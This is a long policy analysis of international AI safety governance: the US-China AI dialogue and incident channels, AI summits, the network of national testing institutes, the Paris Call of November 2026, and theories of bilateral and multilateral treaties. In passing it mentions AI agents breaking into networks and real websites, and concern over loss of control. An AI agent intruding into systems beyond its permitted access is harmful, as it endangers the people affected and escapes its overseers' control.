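It is unconfirmed whether the November round of the dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gave the date as 27 November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin, still described the round as due that month five days after the leaders had met. Neither government appears to have announced a result. A delay of a few weeks would mean little, especially as Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A longer silence would look more like 2024, when officials met once and then stopped.

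### What an incident is, and who answers the call

The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, suggested it could include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A broad definition could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them, while a narrow one might exclude a serious incident. Each government would also be reluctant to report some incidents. Reporting a stolen model, for example, would mean admitting that its companies' security is poor, possibly to the government that stole the model.

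Public statements also do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A finance ministry can run a dialogue, but if AI agents broke into a power grid at night, the person staffing the channel would need to know what their own country's military and intelligence services were doing. They would also need to hear from the company whose agents were responsible, probably within hours.

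A crisis line does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two militaries have talked more since then, including at a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November 2026 and another in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. China's foreign ministry said in September that the two sides would sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). By November, differing views within the US administration had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on AI incidents could take longer than one on ordinary military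 accidents, since the two sides have less experience to draw on.

Verification would be hardest for the Shenzhen understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Human involvement could mean that a commander approves an operation once, or that someone confirms each strike. An officer who accepts a machine's recommendations within seconds is still formally involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in the VOA report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. Even if outsiders could inspect the equipment, they would struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or just accepted the machine's recommendation.

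Incident reporting would be somewhat easier to check. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network and Washington stayed silent, Chinese investigators might find the intrusion anyway and learn that the reporting channel had failed. Neither government would have such a check on an accident that stayed inside a laboratory in the other country.

### New chip restrictions in the same weeks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The rule also covers chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Bessent was leading the dialogue at the time.

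Bessent sees no conflict between the two. He said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials and state media disagree. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published a few days before the new rule, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry called the new rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (reported by 蕭 in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*). The Chinese delegation had made much the same complaint in Geneva.

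The leaders' meeting went ahead despite the new rule, and Trump and Bessent said nobody raised the spying allegations that had just led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. This is modest evidence that the two governments can keep talking about AI safety while they compete over chips. The restrictions could still limit what Chinese officials are willing to disclose, because describing in detail what their best models can do would help Washington judge whether its chip controls were working.

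### Whether the two powers must agree first

Some advocates of an international AI agency think it can work only after the US and China reach a deal. Edelman does not go quite that far, but he makes much of the case for this view in the Brookings discussion. He expects US-China talks to stay at the forefront because the two countries have the most to gain and lose. He also doubts that international organisations can keep up with a technology that national governments already struggle to follow. An agency without the consent of the countries where the leading developers work could write standards, but it would have few frontier models to inspect. And if the US and China could not agree on what counts as a major risk, a conference of 150 governments would be unlikely to settle the question for them.

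American policy gives this view some practical support. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, yet he has agreed to discuss AI with Xi, so a bilateral deal may be the only kind available for now.

An international agency may need both the United States and China to take part without needing them to reach a bilateral deal first. They could negotiate inside a wider body, as rivals often do. Waiting for a deal would also give each a veto over everyone else, perhaps for a long time. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Governments can found agencies without such a deal, as China and its partners did in Shanghai in July 2026. But an agency without the United States has no authority over American developers, so the Shanghai example is evidence only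 that less demanding functions, such as sharing research or setting voluntary standards, can go ahead without a bilateral deal.

Others worry about what would happen if the two powers did agree. Edelman has heard from poorer countries that feel they have to accept AI rules they had no part in making. A deal between the United States and China would address the risks that worry the two governments, which might then put less effort into wider agreements. Some Chinese commentators argued that the United States sought the talks because it feared losing ground after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). That explanation doesn't fit the timing very well, because Trump and Xi had announced the resumption of talks in May, two months before the Shanghai meeting.

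So far the dialogue also contains very little that could replace a wider agreement. It has no published rules or permanent staff, and an incident line between two governments does not stop either from joining a larger body. Other countries would also benefit from the line if it prevented a conflict, as they did from the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963.

The worry about excluding other countries is stronger when one of them suffers the harm. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about OpenAI's agents. Australia is at least an American ally with its own intelligence channels, while Kenya or Brazil might have had nobody to contact. The two powers could reduce this problem by agreeing to pass alerts to any affected country, but their September statements contain no such promise.

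## AI summits and the network of national institutes

Kenya and Brazil have no direct line to Washington or Beijing for AI incidents, but both can attend the AI summits. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and each host since then has chosen its own theme and guest list. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives attendance as 100 people at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi. The last figure presumably includes visitors to the trade exhibition.

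### Four summits and their declarations

The table compares the declarations. The counts for the first three come from *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the count for New Delhi comes from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

| Summit | Signatories | United States and China | Main promises | What it left behind |
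|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 29 | Both signed | Study the risks of frontier AI together | The International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 11 | US signed, China did not | Cooperation between national institutes; separate promises by companies | The network of institutes; the companies' safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 | China signed, US did not | Wider access to AI; attention to jobs and the environment | A platform for public-interest AI |
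| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 | Both endorsed | Inclusive, "human-centric" AI | A voluntary charter on spreading access to AI |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Not yet held | | | |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The main diplomatic success was getting the United States and China to sign the same text. The count of 11 signatories for Seoul covers only the leaders' declaration, which ten countries and the European Union endorsed. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a second statement, which China did not sign although it had sent a delegation. Counting that statement instead gives 28 signatories, about the same as Bletchley.

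The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement. CSIS reports that a British spokesperson thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The US government reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment.

A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia and the EU, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. They may have endorsed it more because of its wording than because of any reconciliation. Fortune (2026) describes it as a non-binding agreement built around broad principles, so governments had little reason to refuse.

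After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits. But the series has hosts through 2028. Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and one of the summit's two priorities includes safe use of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reports.

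The AI summits have continued by custom, with very little formal structure. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, find that the series still relies on informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by each host. They propose a more durable secretariat and two tracks of participation, so that large public events don't displace sustained work on frontier AI.

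### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley backed a review, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. CSIS reports that more than a hundred people took part. The first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, appeared shortly before the Paris summit, where the organisers gave it little prominence. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, complains that the report was discussed in a back room.

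A second edition of the report came out in February 2026, again just before a summit. The report continued despite a summit host with other priorities, partly because the work needs experts and a small staff rather than a new declaration from governments. The British institute provides the secretariat. This arrangement costs little to maintain, but the British government could end it with a budget decision.

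The UN's scientific panel on AI now does similar work under a General Assembly mandate. The mandate probably makes the panel harder to close, but it also means the panel has more governments to satisfy.

### The companies' Seoul commitments

In Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a separate set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would explain how the company tested for severe risks, the threshold at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Companies chose their own thresholds, so two of them could keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

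Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, so those frameworks can't be credited to the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first half of February 2025, around the time of the Paris meeting, so the deadline probably influenced them.

Compliance is harder to establish. CSIS says that many of the companies had complied by the Paris summit, but it gives no method or scores and may mean only that they had published something. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the contents of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how each company identified, analysed and reduced risks, and who was responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

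SaferAI's criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a company can score low without having broken its word. Even a high score does not show that a company follows its framework. Checking that would require comparing the framework with the company's internal decisions about a model that came close to a threshold, and companies rarely publish those decisions.

### How the network of institutes works

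The network of national institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although India hosted a summit.

The members began with joint exercises in which several institutes ran the same tests on the same models. In the first, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, on its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. This exercise was mainly a pilot for later joint work.

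Singapore's institute led a second exercise on two open models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test each model's safeguards, and had both human reviewers and an AI model judge the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so an institute that relied on automatic scoring alone could have missed some failures.

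A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The institutes again focused on testing methods. They learned more from these exercises about how to test than about how dangerous any model was. Because they used publicly available models, nobody had to share privileged access.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names, which probably contributed to the decision. Britain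 also became the network's coordinator. It helps shape the shared work, but the announcement gives it no authority over the other members.

Two months later the members listed eight points of consensus and five open questions in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most of the consensus is basic good practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also consider other languages and cultures, a point the multilingual exercise supports.

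Governments set up the network to work on safety, but its members had left some questions open, including whether a test should always start from a risk model. A risk model is a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Without one, a high score on a biology test shows that a model knows biology but not how much it would help someone make a weapon. The members may have had good reason to leave this question open, since some tests only compare models on public benchmarks.

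The network completed its first guidance document when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance's four parts. In the first, evaluators define the aim and choose suitable benchmarks. In the second, they make results comparable by controlling the settings under which the model answers and the rules for scoring, such as whether a partial refusal counts as safe. The third covers elicitation, which means repeatedly trying to bring out the model's best relevant performance. The fourth covers running the test, including keeping logs and finding bugs.

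Three institutes also wrote papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute considered how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help people build weapons or bypass safeguards. France's institute advised institutes with little money to start with light tests and to ask which results would change someone's decision. AISI mentions no paper on risk models. The members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

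In February the British institute said it would lead work on more detailed guidance later in the year, and the network delivered that guidance. The promise was modest, but outsiders can see that the members kept it.

### The same institutes in two kinds of agreement

The network and the bilateral agreements depend largely on the same people. The British institute works with its American, Australian and Canadian counterparts under separate arrangements, and all four belong to the network. The summits helped produce both kinds of cooperation, since the US-UK memorandum followed from commitments at Bletchley.

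A network of ten institutes can agree on a testing method once, which is far easier than negotiating it separately in each of the 45 possible pairs. But the full network is a poor place to discuss an unreleased model's most dangerous abilities, because each additional participant increases the risk of a leak and the developer may have given access to only one government. Two institutes that trust each other can handle such details more easily. They can also try out a method together and then bring it to the network.

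The overlap also creates a shared weakness, because another loss of access to American models would hurt both the British institute's work in the network and its bilateral partnerships. So far the network has continued despite strain between its members. It completed its guidance in July 2026, weeks after the US directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models, with the United States still a member. But the directive had not made it harder to agree on how to write a test report. No public account of the September dispute over British access describes the network helping to resolve it.

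### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives, researchers and others, many of them by video. The meeting was separate from the summit series and produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The call refers to the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, among other efforts. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text.

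The first of its three commitments is that governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format through a public repository. The text recognises a role for the network of institutes in making results comparable.

Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers are to disclose their models' abilities and known risks and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

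Under the third, the signatories will share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger. Governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil-society groups. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part without signing, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did representatives of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, according to ABC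 Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that loss of control over AI was a security problem that required international cooperation. Her government still declined to join the Call, and its spokesman said it was too early to favour a particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Takaichi instead promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had launched.

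CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk, and BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how it will be enforced. The criticism is largely right. The signatories promise "strict compliance" only with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so the promise means little where no such standards exist. Developers can also decide that a particular evaluation would not be appropriate.

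The Call goes beyond the Seoul commitments in some respects. It brings governments and companies into the same text and covers incident reports and whistleblowers. It will be easy to check in a year whether the promised public repository and whistleblower channels exist, but checking the shutdown mechanisms would require access to the companies' systems.

### What a count of signatures leaves out

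The number of governments that signed the Paris Call is uncertain. The Dutch government's page lists nine signatories, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six on the Canadian page. These nine are the same as France plus the eight countries whose leaders attended, so the Dutch list may have been copied from the attendance list. Its entry for Japan contradicts the Japanese government's account. Britain or Sierra Leone could have signed later, since the Call remained open to new endorsements.

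The texts also differ. On the Canadian page, the participants want quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch page and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. Verification is one of the hardest things to get governments and companies to accept, and counting signatories would not show whether all of them had endorsed it.

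Summit totals can also mislead as a measure of success, because they count every endorsement equally, whether or not the signatory has any authority over a frontier developer. The first 88 endorsements in New Delhi came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). New Delhi's total was more than eight times Seoul's, but Seoul's smaller group included the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and the companies made their own promises there.

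A signature also records only what a government was willing to say at the time. The United States signed at Bletchley, refused to sign in Paris and endorsed the text in New Delhi, yet it remained a listed signatory of the Bletchley Declaration throughout. The growth from 29 signatories to 91 shows that more governments want a place in these discussions, but it is very weak evidence that they have accepted more demanding obligations, because the broader texts were also easier to sign.

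### Whether the summits drifted away from safety

The summits' official names changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. RUSI says that the Paris organisers dropped risk as a priority altogether, and that companies' safety frameworks were discussed at events in hotels elsewhere in the city. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accuses the organisers of ignoring promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi as continuing the shift from governance and safety to innovation and national AI champions.

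The network of institutes is better evidence than the national institutes for the usual defence of the summits, which is that their declarations matter less than the bodies they created. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of Bletchley, but Britain had already set up a taskforce on frontier AI and would probably have kept some kind of testing body without a summit. Ten governments had to agree to form the network, which they did in Seoul, and it met six months later. It is hard to see what else would have brought them together that year.

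This reply is stronger for Bletchley and Seoul than for the later summits. All three lasting products came from those first two summits, which were smaller and focused on frontier risks. Paris and New Delhi added no comparable safety body. They did provide a publication date for the Safety Report, and the network also planned to meet in New Delhi. A scientific conference could have served these purposes almost as well, since the network's meetings in San Diego and Seoul each took place alongside one.

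The later summits had other aims, and many of the governments attending cared more about access to AI than about frontier risks. A Kenyan or Brazilian minister might reasonably deny that a summit on jobs and access had drifted from its purpose. Critics who say the summits drifted are right about the official agenda, but they assume that one series of meetings should serve everybody. Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks, which would remove some of the conflict between these priorities.

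The drift has not been permanent either. Macron hosted the 2025 summit that pushed safety aside, but 21 months later he gathered governments and developers to discuss loss of control. By then AI agents had broken into real websites, and models were far more capable. He did not wait for the Geneva summit, and invited about 50 people instead of a thousand. Takaichi told the same meeting that Japan would hold an AI summit soon. Governments that want commitments on frontier AI may increasingly arrange their own small meetings. These would be quicker to organise but leave the same few institutes with more overlapping promises to carry out.

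## Theories of how bilateral and multilateral agreements affect each other

Political scientists have tried to explain when a bilateral agreement helps a wider one and when it hinders it. Most of their work concerns trade, tax and nuclear weapons, so its implications for AI have to be inferred. Blum (2008), in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, observes that people often prefer bilateral or multilateral agreements out of political instinct or bureaucratic habit, without much study of how either works.

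### Three possible relations

A bilateral agreement can be a first step towards a wider one. Two governments work out a testing method or a way to protect secrets, and others later adopt it instead of developing their own. Outsiders may also ask to join because staying out has become expensive, as when a free-trade area takes business from exporters in a neighbouring country.

A bilateral agreement can also be a substitute for a multilateral one. Once the governments with the most to gain have their own deals, they have less reason to make concessions for a wider one. Foreign investment, which has more than 2,700 bilateral treaties and no general multilateral one, may be an example. But the bilateral treaties may instead have filled a gap that would have existed anyway, because developing countries had rejected the compensation rule that richer countries wanted, and later talks on a multilateral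 agreement failed. Bilateral talks can also undermine an existing multilateral agreement. Chatham House's *As nuclear negotiations show, US bilateral deal-making is no substitute for multilateralism* (2025) warns that prioritizing American talks with Iran over negotiations under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could endanger the treaty.

Finally, a bilateral agreement can supplement a wider one. The wider agreement sets terms that most governments can accept, and governments use bilateral ones to win over those that need something extra or to cover matters too sensitive for a large group.

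The US-UK memorandum and the network of institutes both exist today, which is compatible with all three relations, but different evidence would support each one. If the memorandum was a first step, later multilateral texts should contain methods that the US and UK institutes developed together. If it was a substitute, governments with good bilateral access should lose interest in the network. If it was a supplement, both arrangements should continue and do different work.

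How bilateral and multilateral agreements affect each other may depend on what bilateral deals do to outsiders. *Negotiating Free Trade* (Aghion, Antràs and Helpman, 2004) models a leading country that can sign trade deals one after another or negotiate with everyone at once. In its baseline case, deals among some countries neither help nor hurt the rest, and all countries together gain at least as much as they would in separate groups, so the leader is indifferent between the two routes. The choice starts to matter when a deal makes countries outside it better or worse off. If two AI institutes find a flaw and the developer fixes it for all its users, other countries benefit without joining anything, but if the institutes share early warnings only with each other, other countries have a reason to join.

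### Negotiating costs and the price of reluctant members

Thompson and Verdier (2014), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, ask why governments choose bilateral or multilateral agreements. They imagine a few founding states trying to persuade others to join an arrangement. Each agreement takes resources to draft, negotiate and monitor, and the total multiplies when every pair of states needs its own. A hundred states would need 4,950 bilateral agreements.

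A common agreement avoids most of that cost but creates another. It usually offers everyone the same terms, which must be attractive enough for the most reluctant state the founders want to include. States that would have joined for less therefore get more than they needed, and Thompson and Verdier call this excess the "member surplus". A buyer has the same problem if he must pay every seller the price that the most expensive one demands.

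The surplus is large only if some states find it much more costly to comply than others and each state's behaviour has large effects abroad. Without those effects, the founders would not pay much to change that behaviour. Thompson and Verdier predict multilateral agreements where only the negotiating costs are high, and bilateral ones where only the surplus is high. Where both are high, they expect a combination of the two, with the largest number of states left out.

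Human rights fit the first prediction. Repressive governments would have to give up a lot to comply, but their abuses do little direct harm to other states, so the founders offered few incentives and relied on broad multilateral treaties. In climate policy, compliance is expensive and noncompliance does great harm to other states. Governments negotiated two global treaties, and the European Union then let Japan, Canada and Russia count more of the carbon absorbed by their land towards their Kyoto targets. Only 38 countries accepted binding targets.

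The evidence is suggestive at best, because Thompson and Verdier chose the four fields themselves and used their own judgment to rate the costs in each as high or low. They concede that trade only partly fits their theory, which predicted more exclusion, because the trade system grew from 23 members to more than three-quarters of all states.

### An example with ten institutes

Suppose ten AI institutes want to exchange test results, and one of them, the founder, is trying to recruit the other nine. In this example, with invented figures, an agreement between two institutes costs £20,000 in officials' time. A single agreement among all ten costs £300,000, because ten sets of lawyers have to accept every clause.

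Connecting every pair requires 45 agreements and costs £900,000. A hub, in which the founder signs with each of the others, requires nine agreements and costs £180,000. The hub is the cheapest option, but the other institutes can exchange results only through the founder, which may be unwilling to pass them on.

The common text is cheapest if all the institutes need to deal with each other directly. If fewer than 15 pairs need an agreement, bilateral agreements cost less than the common text, since 15 of them would cost the same £300,000.

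Now suppose that one institute will join only if the founder pays £80,000 for a secure computer system, while the other eight would join without payment. Under separate agreements, the founder pays only that one institute, but under a common text with identical terms, it must offer £80,000 to all nine.

| Arrangement | Number of agreements | Cost if everyone is willing | Cost with one reluctant institute |
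|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair signs | 45 | £900,000 | £980,000 |
| Founder as hub | 9 | £180,000 | £260,000 |
| Common text, identical terms | 1 | £300,000 | £1,020,000 |
| Common text plus one side agreement | 2 | Not needed | £400,000 |

The uniform text used to cost a third as much as 45 separate agreements and now costs slightly more. It becomes the more expensive option once the reluctant institute's price passes £75,000. The cheapest way to connect everyone directly is now a common text with a side agreement for the reluctant institute. Including that institute adds £100,000, negotiation costs included, so a founder who values its participation at less than that should leave it out.

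This solution works only if the founder knows who is reluctant. If all nine claimed to need £80,000 and the founder couldn't tell who was bluffing, the founder would need nine side agreements, and the total would rise to £1.2 million. The uniform text would again be the cheapest way to connect everyone. Thompson and Verdier conclude more generally that tailoring deals to each state stops saving money when states can hide what they need.

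### Separate bargains beside a nuclear treaty

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, found this kind of mixture in the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. His model treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer and the other states as sellers of their right to build a bomb. Each of the other states has a rival that might build one too. The payment it needs in return for disarming is

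a = z − c − d

where z is the strength of the rivalry, c is the cost of building the weapon, and d is the sanction for refusing to join. A country with a rivalry of 10, a building cost of 3 and a sanction of 2 needs a payment of 5. Doubling the sanction cuts the payment to 3. However, sanctions also bring in countries that would rather have stayed out, so the buyer needs a heavier penalty to stop them from cheating later.

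Countries with little need for a bomb, such as Mexico and Senegal, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on its terms alone. Others needed a separate bargain. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep American troops in the country. South Korea gave up the purchase. No offer was good enough for Israel, India and Pakistan, which have never signed.

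The bargain with South Korea is a good example of a supplement because it dealt with a problem that the treaty alone had not solved. But the United States had promised to defend many of its allies long before the treaty existed, so two arrangements can support each other even if no one designed one to supplement the other.

### A common model for separate treaties

In international tax, by contrast, governments sign binding bilateral treaties based on a shared, non-binding model. When a company based in one country earns income in another, both countries may try to tax that income. In the 1920s, the League of Nations set out to draft a multilateral treaty on the problem. Governments rejected the treaty but supported a model convention that pairs of countries could adapt, and the OECD later took over the work. Rixen (2008), in *The Institutional Design of International Double Taxation Avoidance*,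 counts 333 bilateral tax treaties in 1963, when the OECD published its first model, and 1,582 in 1998. Almost all of the more than 2,000 treaties in force when he wrote followed the model.

Rixen explains the arrangement by separating two problems. The technical problem is how to define and classify income so that two tax systems fit together. Any workable definition is fine if both countries use it, so governments follow the model without being forced to. The other problem is which country gets the revenue. The answer depends on which country invests more in the other, which varies from pair to pair.

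To test this, Rixen studied the taxes that 80 treaties let a country charge on dividends, interest and royalties paid to foreign investors. The rates were higher where investment between the two countries was more lopsided. By his estimate, the difference in lopsidedness between the US-Japan pair and the Australia-New Zealand pair accounted for a difference of about 5.5 percentage points in their treaty rates. This supports his explanation only modestly, because investment, bargaining power and wealth together accounted for about 6% of the variation in rates, and the type of income mattered much more.

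A model text can also change the costs in the example of the ten institutes. If the institutes spent £50,000 on a model and each bilateral agreement then cost only £5,000, all 45 would cost £275,000 including the model, slightly less than the common text. But the agreements would be nearly identical and might in effect amount to a multilateral agreement. In *The Power of Boilerplate*, Arel-Bundock asks when tax treaties are "multilateralism in disguise".

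The countries that write a model treaty have an advantage. The OECD's model tax treaty favours countries that invest abroad, as most OECD members do. Poorer countries mostly followed it because it was the best available on technical grounds, although the United Nations published a rival model that was more favourable to them. American and British testers could gain a similar advantage in AI if other institutes adopt their methods before having much say in them.

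### Whether to start with a small group

The case for beginning a demanding agreement with the countries most committed to it starts from a problem with the evidence on treaties. States keep most of their international promises even though they are rarely punished for breaking them, and some scholars had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

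One measure of an agreement's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a model that uses this measure, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. They can sustain a 5% cut if each would respond to cheating by raising its own tariff for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

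The same three scholars argued in 1998 that organisations tend to become deeper if they start small and admit others gradually. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with an example of eleven states, ranked from the most to the least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven vote on a single limit, they adopt the one the sixth state prefers. If the five most willing states form their own group, they adopt the third state's preferred limit, which is much stricter.

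Gilligan thinks this conclusion depends on the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy, which many agreements do not require. The Kyoto Protocol gave countries different targets for greenhouse gases, so a lenient target for one did not require lenient targets for the rest. When obligations vary, leaving out a reluctant state only loses whatever that state would have contributed.

His argument is persuasive for the founding of an agreement, but problems may arise later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a working paper on the world trade system, raises the possibility that an organisation becomes less effective as it admits more states. Trade negotiators decide by consensus, so each new member can hold up a decision, whatever its own obligations.

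### Informal texts and overlapping institutions

Governments often choose informal agreements over treaties. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that they do so because informal agreements are quick to conclude, avoid ratification, attract less attention and are easy to revise. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whom Rixen quotes on the tax model, add that a non-binding text leaves "flexibility in implementation" when countries' circumstances differ. All of these reasons apply to AI. A treaty that took three years to negotiate and ratify could contain tests that were long out of date for current models.

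These advantages also count against the idea that a memorandum is a first step towards a treaty. If governments chose an informal text because the technology changes quickly, they will still have that reason next year. They would need a new reason to want a treaty, such as an accident or evidence that a partner had exploited the loose wording.

Governments may instead go on adding informal arrangements. Writing about climate change in 2011, Robert Keohane and David Victor described a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. They thought it could adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty and could suit governments with very different interests. The memoranda, summits, network and UN panel on AI already form something similar. If one of these stalls, work can continue in another. But a government that dislikes a demanding proposal can take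 the subject to a less demanding body.

### What the theories predict for AI

Thompson and Verdier's theory suggests that AI should have a mixture of bilateral and multilateral agreements. Only a few states are home to frontier developers, and they would give up far more than others by opening models to inspection. A dangerous model can cause harm anywhere, and compliance is hard to check. Negotiating costs and the member surplus should therefore both be high, which implies common texts, bilateral deals and many states left out of the more demanding commitments. This is roughly what exists today, but it only weakly supports the theory, because Thompson and Verdier think mixtures are more common than pure cases in any field.

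Verdier's model would suggest that the United States and China need separate bargains, since a strong rivalry makes states harder to persuade to accept restraint. But his founders were the strongest states, and they were persuading weaker ones. In AI, Britain and other countries that want outside testing are trying to persuade the countries where the models are built, and they have less to offer or threaten them with. Verdier's founders could also do without the states that were hardest to persuade, which in AI would probably include the United States and China.

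Rixen's reasoning implies that AI testing methods can spread through voluntary guidance, as the network of institutes is attempting, while access to unreleased models stays bilateral. The comparison with tax is imperfect because a government that wants its own companies' models to look safe might prefer an easy test, whereas two tax authorities both want a definition that works. Shared testing methods may therefore need more checking than shared tax definitions.

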